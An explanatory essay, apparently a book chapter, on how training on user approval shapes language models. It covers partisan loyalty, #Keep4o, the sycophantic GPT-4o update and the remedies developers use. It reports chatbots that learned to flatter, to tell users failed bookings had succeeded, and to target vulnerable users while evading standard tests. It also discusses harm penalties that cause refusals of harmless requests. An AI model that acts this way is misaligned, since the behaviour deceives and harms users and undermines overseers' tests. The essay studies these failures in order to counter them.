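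DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, came closer to testing loyalty by changing what people believed about the chatbot. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, and instructed ChatGPT to correct it truthfully. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version also mentioned possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

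| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data favoured the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus Altman's possible ties and the photograph | 0.86 |

The stronger message made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. Participants who saw it also argued more and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20).

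Ordinary caution would explain much of this apparent hostility to a rival side, since anyone might trust a source less after learning that its information was skewed. The photograph, the purest sign of whose side the chatbot was on, was part of an addition that lowered persuasion by only another 0.07 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The effect was also no clearer among strong partisans or people who especially distrusted the other party, for whom loyalty should matter most. Nobody read that ChatGPT favoured their *own* party, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more forgiving of that bias.

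Such labels may soon be hard to avoid. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite President Trump's order against "woke AI" in the federal government and QuitGPT, a campaign by left-wing organisers that followed political donations by AI companies and their executives. If supporters of one party leave a chatbot, a larger share of its feedback will come from supporters of the other, even if no user changes how they rate.

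### Attachment to GPT-4o

People can also become attached to a model for non-political reasons. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, months after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that was too flattering. Users organised on X under #Keep4o. VentureBeat reports that they valued the older model's conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency.

OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o, then announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it had brought the model back because some paying users preferred it and needed more time to move work such as creative ideation. It added that developers could still use GPT-4o through its API.

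The announcement set off another round of protest. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Reddit users planned demonstrations at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) calls the campaign "a global coalition of AI users and developers" and the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". Posts about fairness and users' autonomy attracted more engagement than posts about technical preferences or nostalgia, according to HackerNoon's *The uncanny moment when software became irreplaceable*.

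A shared name, a grievance and an opponent are consistent with group loyalty but don't establish it. People who lose a bus route also form a campaign, give it a name and complain of unfairness, and they may just want the service back.

The reasons users gave mostly fit this plainer reading. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who said that people had built long-term creative projects, emotional support routines and study workflows around GPT-4o. These are gains, b, in the approval rule, and losing them would annoy even someone who had never met another GPT-4o user. An analysis of 1,482 #Keep4o posts found that about 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a relationship and about 13% mentioned relying on it for work. The attachment is closer to loyalty, but company and comfort are also benefits a person can value for their own sake.

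The protesters were also angry with OpenAI, which made GPT-4o, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Any loyalty they felt was to the model or to one another, not to the company, so a test that attributed an answer to "OpenAI" could fail to detect it.

The protests were about losing access, so they provide no evidence that users would excuse a harmful answer from GPT-4o and condemn the same answer from GPT-5. Some might, but the loss of a product they valued is a simpler explanation and accounts for nearly everything users said and did.

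This also applies to GPT-4o's ratings. Once GPT-5 was the default, people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT had deliberately chosen it. They would probably have rated its answers highly even if they judged each one only on its merits, so a higher positivity rate than GPT-5's would not be a sign of loyalty.

### A blind-and-credited test

Researchers can test for loyalty directly by showing people the same harmful answer, labelled as coming from different sides. The landlord's advertisement that leaves out the damp bedroom suits this test because the future tenant suffers equally whichever side produced it. This avoids the problem with the undemocratic candidates, whose conduct hurt different people depending on their party.

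One group sees the advertisement with no source. A second group reads that it came from a chatbot built by supporters of their own party, and a third reads that it came from one built by supporters of the rival party. Each person should see only one version, since anyone who saw all three would guess the purpose. Afterwards, the researchers should tell participants that the labels were invented. Suppose each group has 500 people and the results are as follows.

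| Label | Approve of the answer | Difference from blind |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | 30% | – |
| Own side | 42% | +12 points |
| Rival side | 22% | −8 points |

The gap between the two sides is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 26. Because the wording was identical and the labels were randomly assigned, the label must have caused the gap. At least 20 in every 100 people would approve of the answer when it is labelled as coming from their own side but not when it is labelled as coming from the other.

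If seeing their own side's label never turns people against an answer, and seeing the rival's never wins them over, the results divide 100 people into four groups. Twenty-two approve whoever wrote the answer, 8 approve unless it came from the rival side, 12 approve only if it came from their own, and 58 never approve. Loyalty can't explain the 22, who may have missed the harm or decided that a good advertisement was worth the harm. It also doesn't explain the 30% approval in the blind group, the only figure that an ordinary task without labels would have produced.

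People may read an answer from their own side less critically, so the 20-point gap doesn't prove that they recognised the harm and excused it. If they do read it less critically, the label changes v as well as g. To check, the researchers can ask everyone to name any harm the answer might do. If 60% of the rival-side group mention the damp but only 40% of the own-side group do, part of the gap comes from how closely people read the answer.

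People may also treat the label as information. Someone who thinks their own side is generally more honest might assume that the landlord meant to mention the damp later. That person is judging the source, perhaps badly, rather than forgiving a known wrong. Asking people how likely they think the harm is would help tell the two apart, though loyal people may play down a harm to justify approving of it.

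Testing a harmless answer with the same labels would show whether the favouritism is specific to harm. If 80% of people approve of an honest advertisement from their own side and 60% approve of one from the rival side, the labels again make a 20-point difference. People would then be favouring their side in general rather than excusing its wrongdoing.

The result would also apply only to the loyalty tested. Party labels might matter more for an answer about immigration than for one about a damp flat, and might not matter at all to a #Keep4o supporter. A test of that group should label the answers "GPT-4o" and "GPT-5" instead.

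Even real loyalty may have little effect on a trained model. Suppose the same percentages were the shares of people who preferred the dishonest advertisement to an honest one. All three are below half, so with β at 0.1 and a starting rate of 10%, training would make the dishonest version rare under any label. With the own-side label, the model would produce it about 0.4% of the time. But if the blind share were 45% and the own-side label raised it by the same 12 points, to 57%, the model would produce the dishonest version about 65% of the time instead of about 1.5%.

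## Changing how feedback is collected and used

After working out why people approved of a harmful output, an auditor must advise the developer on how to respond. If the developer does nothing, it will train the model on that approval as it stands. OpenAI came close to doing this in April 2025, when it added ChatGPT users' ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o. A few months earlier, researchers had shown with simulated users how much worse the results could be.

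### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also tried to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

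A check can fail in this way even if no one removes it. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, while thumbs ratings score it 0.405 higher, the gap that a 60% preference implies. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the combined gap is 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.405, or about −0.23. With β at 0.1 and a starting rate of 10%, as in the earlier examples, training would cut the flattering answer's rate to about 1%. If the two signals have equal weight, the gap is about +0.05 and the rate rises to 16%.

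OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because of the users' approval.

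The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This doesn't prove that the thumbs signal caused the sycophancy, since OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. But users' approval was part of both the training and the case for release. If users like flattery, an A/B test based on their ratings can't detect a model that has learned to flatter them.

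OpenAI may also have had a clearer warning than its posts suggest. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the summary, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the reporters' own article, adds that OpenAI's leaders had been receiving puzzling emails since March from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

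In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier of its two posts, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the second post, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

### Training on simulated users

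In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on user ratings alone. The users were simulated, because repeatedly training a chatbot to exploit real people would have been expensive and probably unethical.

The researchers set up four kinds of conversation, in which a user talked to a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling or drug use, tried to book something, wondered whether to try something harmful, or asked a political question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. In most conversations, the same model also played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

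In each round, the researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. Using a method that doesn't need preference pairs, they trained the chatbot to give more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second. The retrained chatbot then held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

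The chatbot had had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and violence, agreeing with extreme political views and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. The simulated users didn't recognise the harm in the false booking claims because they couldn't see the booking system's error message, but those who wanted encouragement to take drugs could see the harm they were rewarding.

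In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the rest appropriate advice. It could identify the 2% from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it also learned to target them when the notes didn't mention this.

This kind of targeting can make a developer's overall figures look better. Suppose 2% of users prefer the harmful answer 60% of the time, and the other 98% prefer it 10% of the time. If the model can tell the two groups apart, training with β at 0.1 raises the rate of the harmful answer from 10% to 86% for the small group and cuts it to almost zero for everyone else. The overall rate falls from 10% to 1.7%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem in the chatbot that targeted 2% of users.

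The experiments show what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues chose how the simulated users would respond, and some situations were artificial. For example, the booking system always failed, and users who took a harmful step were made to enjoy it. The researchers also think that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because a model normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer.

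Adding ordinary safety data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the chatbot much safer than it was.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

If people approve of harmful outputs because the harm comes later, developers can ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) avoids waiting months for each rating by simulating the consequences.

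In the main experiment, a chatbot helped a customer choose between three products, such as televisions. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which products met it. After asking questions, the customer bought one of the products or nothing. In ordinary training, an evaluator rates the conversation at this point. In hindsight training, the evaluator first learns how the purchase turned out. A language model played both the customer and the evaluator and produced 10,000 preference pairs for training.

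A chatbot can improve an immediate rating by raising false hopes, but it can improve a hindsight rating only by helping the customer make a better choice, because the simulation works out how good the television is without using what the chatbot said about it. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

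The researchers then tested the two chatbots on 200 people, who rated them before and after learning how their purchase had turned out. A purchase scored −1 for utility if it didn't meet the requirement and up to 1 if it did, depending on whether a cheaper product would also have met it. Buying nothing scored 0.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
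| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, although customers of the first would on average have been better off buying nothing. This is good evidence that hindsight can reveal a harm people had missed. It is weaker evidence about people who know about a later harm but give it little weight, because these customers couldn't see the products' features.

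The method's main weakness is that it can only account for harms that the simulation includes. Predicting how a family quarrel will develop is much harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. In the test with real people, participants who bought nothing didn't learn anything more, so they couldn't use their second ratings to penalise a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

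Hindsight ratings should also record how good or bad the outcome was. The reply that sided with the man who missed his sister's birthday dinner would get 80% approval even a year later. If evaluators instead gave each of 100 simulated outcomes a score, the 80 without a rift would get +3 and the 20 with one would get 3 − 20 = −17. The average would be −1, so training would discourage the reply.

### Ratings from other people

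Asking users to rate advice after they have seen its results may not protect other people. A user who poisoned a neighbour's tree on an AI's advice may be just as pleased with that advice a year later, so the developer needs ratings from someone else.

People in the neighbour's position know how much the harm would hurt, and they have no reason to discount it to a twentieth of its size. But they may object to answers that are fair. A restaurant owner would mark down an honest bad review, and an employer might mark down a letter that helps a worker claim unpaid wages. It would probably be best to ask affected people how much an answer would hurt them, and to ask independent people whether the harm is justified. The results from elections suggest that independent raters will probably be stricter than users.

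Williams and colleagues tested a version of independent judgement in which an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, screened the simulated conversations and removed those it classified as harmful before they could be used for training. This often reduced harmful behaviour but didn't reliably prevent it. The model was good at recognising harmful replies about therapy and politics, but often missed subtler harm in conversations about bookings and risky decisions.

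Even where the judge recognised the harm and the worst conversations were removed, the chatbot could still learn to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. This is probably because users still gave higher ratings to the slightly more harmful replies among them, so training continued to favour such replies.

### Subtracting a harm score

When a single preference rating covers both usefulness and harm, developers can train a second model on separate harm labels and subtract its score from the approval score.

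Take the two-answer example again, in which 60% of people prefer the harmful answer. Their approval gives it a score 0.405 higher than the harmless one, and with β at 0.1 training raises its rate from 10% to 86%. Suppose the developer wants to bring the rate down to 1% instead. The odds of the harmful answer then have to fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99, so training has to divide them by 11. Since training multiplies the odds by exp(gap / β), the gap has to be

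β × ln(1/11) = 0.1 × (−2.398) ≈ −0.240

Approval has already contributed +0.405, so the harm penalty has to be

0.405 + 0.240 = 0.645

A penalty of 0.405 would only cancel out the approval and leave the rate at 10%.

The penalty works only if the harm score detects the harm. If the score misses the harm on half of the prompts, the model gives the harmful answer 86% of the time on those prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, or about 44% of the time overall.

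The outcome is worse if each prompt has two possible harmful answers and the harm score detects only one. Suppose the model initially gives each harmful answer 5% of the time and a harmless answer 90% of the time. Training divides the weight of the detected answer by 11, from 0.05 to about 0.005, and multiplies the weight of the undetected one by 57.7, from 0.05 to about 2.88. The harmless answer keeps its weight of 0.9. Harmful answers then make up 2.89/3.79, or about 76%, of the model's output. A larger penalty would make almost no difference, because it wouldn't apply to the undetected answer.

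Williams and colleagues saw a similar shift when they filtered the booking conversations. The chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about failed bookings. For instance, it questioned whether they wanted to travel in bad weather. They also tried treating the conversations the judge had rejected as thumbs-down examples, which is closer to a harm penalty, but no version of the filter was clearly best.

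Developers can limit the damage from missed harm by optimising less. With β at 1, only about 11% of the answers in the last example would be harmful. But the model would also learn less from correct feedback.

### Hiding the source

If people excuse an answer because it comes from their own side, developers can hide the source before asking for a rating. The blind-and-credited test can show whether this is worth doing. Hiding the source is easy with paid raters. Users know which chatbot they are talking to, but a developer can still show them two answers without saying which version of the model wrote each.

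Blind ratings can't stop raters from favouring an answer out of loyalty to what it says, and fans of GPT-4o may recognise its style without a label. On political questions, developers could look for answers that people on both sides approve of. If two parties are the same size, an answer that 90% of one and 20% of the other like has an average approval of 55%. An answer that 52% of each party like has a lower average, but its score is less likely to be the result of loyalty. This method would still reward harmful answers if both parties approved of harming a third group.

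### A veto on release

A harm penalty can limit the effect of people's approval, but stronger approval can outweigh it. The table shows what happens to the penalty of 0.645 when more people like the harmful answer, assuming the harm score detects the harm every time.

| Judgements favouring the harmful answer | New rate without a penalty | New rate with a penalty of 0.645 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 14% | 0.03% |
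| 60% | 86% | 1% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 46% |
| 80% | Almost 100% | 99.5% |

A developer can test the finished model for harm that no amount of approval should excuse, and refuse to release it if it fails. In April 2025, OpenAI already had tests that could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It also tracked problems such as hallucination and deception, though it usually didn't let them block a release. After the GPT-4o update, it promised that these and other behaviour problems, such as sycophancy, could also block a release.

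A veto can fail because the tests measure the wrong thing or because their threshold hides harm to a small group. In the earlier example of targeting, a rule that allowed harmful answers in up to 2% of conversations would have passed the model, even though the model gave vulnerable users harmful answers 86% of the time. Developers should therefore limit the rate of harmful answers for each kind of user as well as the average rate.

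Managers may also give way to commercial pressure. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and warned staff that the new, safer version wasn't resonating with users. The report doesn't show that OpenAI weakened any safeguard as a result. But a veto is most likely to fail when a popular model would bring users back, so the people who can lift it shouldn't be responsible for the product's growth.

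### Whether this is paternalistic

Many of these remedies override what someone approved. An adult who enjoys flattery or wants advice on something risky may reasonably ask why a company should decide it is bad for them. Some people also lose something they value. According to ProPakistani, adult users told OpenAI that the safer GPT-5 felt colder and that they had "lost a friend". In *Lecture 13*, Lambert recalls that the #Keep4o protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users within about 24 hours.

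Penalising harm can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose a model answers a harmless question 90% of the time and otherwise refuses, and 60% of people prefer the answer. Training on these preferences would raise the rate of answering to 99.8%. If the harm score wrongly penalised the answer by 0.645, training would instead lower the rate from 90% to 45%. Such mistakes are probably common, since most of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds on Chatbot Arena appeared harmless.

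The objection is sound when users understand the harm, bear all of it themselves and still want the answer. Someone who knows a chatbot is flattering them, and still thinks a year later that it was worth it, has a good case for being left alone. But users can't consent to harm on behalf of a neighbour or an ex. They also can't consent for other users, and training on one person's approval makes the model behave the same way with people who never wanted it.

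A developer who trains on better-informed ratings is still following people's own judgement, so isn't overruling them in the same sense. In the shopping experiment, for example, customers rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings much lower the second time, once they knew what they had bought.

Developers can also fulfil a user's request without training the model on the user's approval of the result. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that users should have more control over ChatGPT's behaviour where this was safe and feasible, including a choice of default personalities. People who want a warmer chatbot could then have one without making it warmer for everyone. This works less well for sycophancy, because the people sycophancy harms most may be the ones who choose it. OpenAI also said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on the defaults, which would at least give users a say in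 where the limits are.

Developers can penalize needless refusals as well as harm. They can test the model on harmless requests that look dangerous, and set the penalty for harm only after seeing how many it refuses. They can also reward safe answers that still help, which would give users less reason to prefer harmful ones.

### What developers said in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a way to use feedback without rewarding approval. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Anthropic used common kinds of pushback to write artificial conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's written principles.

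Anthropic then tested its new models on real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Each new model was given part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, which made it harder to stop being sycophantic. The new models were less sycophantic, but Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things had also changed. It doesn't say whether it also uses thumbs ratings as a reward.

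Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training used ordinary RLHF data from chats. Anthropic now also trains Claude on documents that reflect its principles and on examples of good answers to difficult questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists information from users among the training data for the model, which OpenAI released in May 2026. This could include ratings, but the description is too broad to tell. The card explains more clearly how OpenAI uses feedback in testing. OpenAI takes conversations in which users reported factual errors, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses another AI model with web access to check the answers.

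In these tests, a user's click helps the developer find a conversation worth examining, but the new answer is judged by something other than the user's approval. This is safer than rewarding every thumbs-up. But OpenAI's set of reported errors can't include mistakes that nobody noticed. Anthropic's method can find answers that users wrongly approved of, because pressing thumbs-up also shares the conversation.

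OpenAI also checked GPT-5.5 Instant for emotional reliance, using simulated conversations and trials with real users. The simulations showed a small decline that wasn't statistically significant, and the trials showed no increase in undesirable responses. On deliberately difficult prompts about gore, the share of acceptable answers fell from 86.7% for the previous model to 70.3%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, and described extra protection against gore only for users it believed might be under 18.

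Some developers still use approval more directly, as the CharacterFlywheel project does when it ranks answers.

Even when a developer finds and removes a bad reward, the next model may already have learned from it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless example, in which a reward signal encouraged models to mention goblins. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested the model noticed that it mentioned goblins too.
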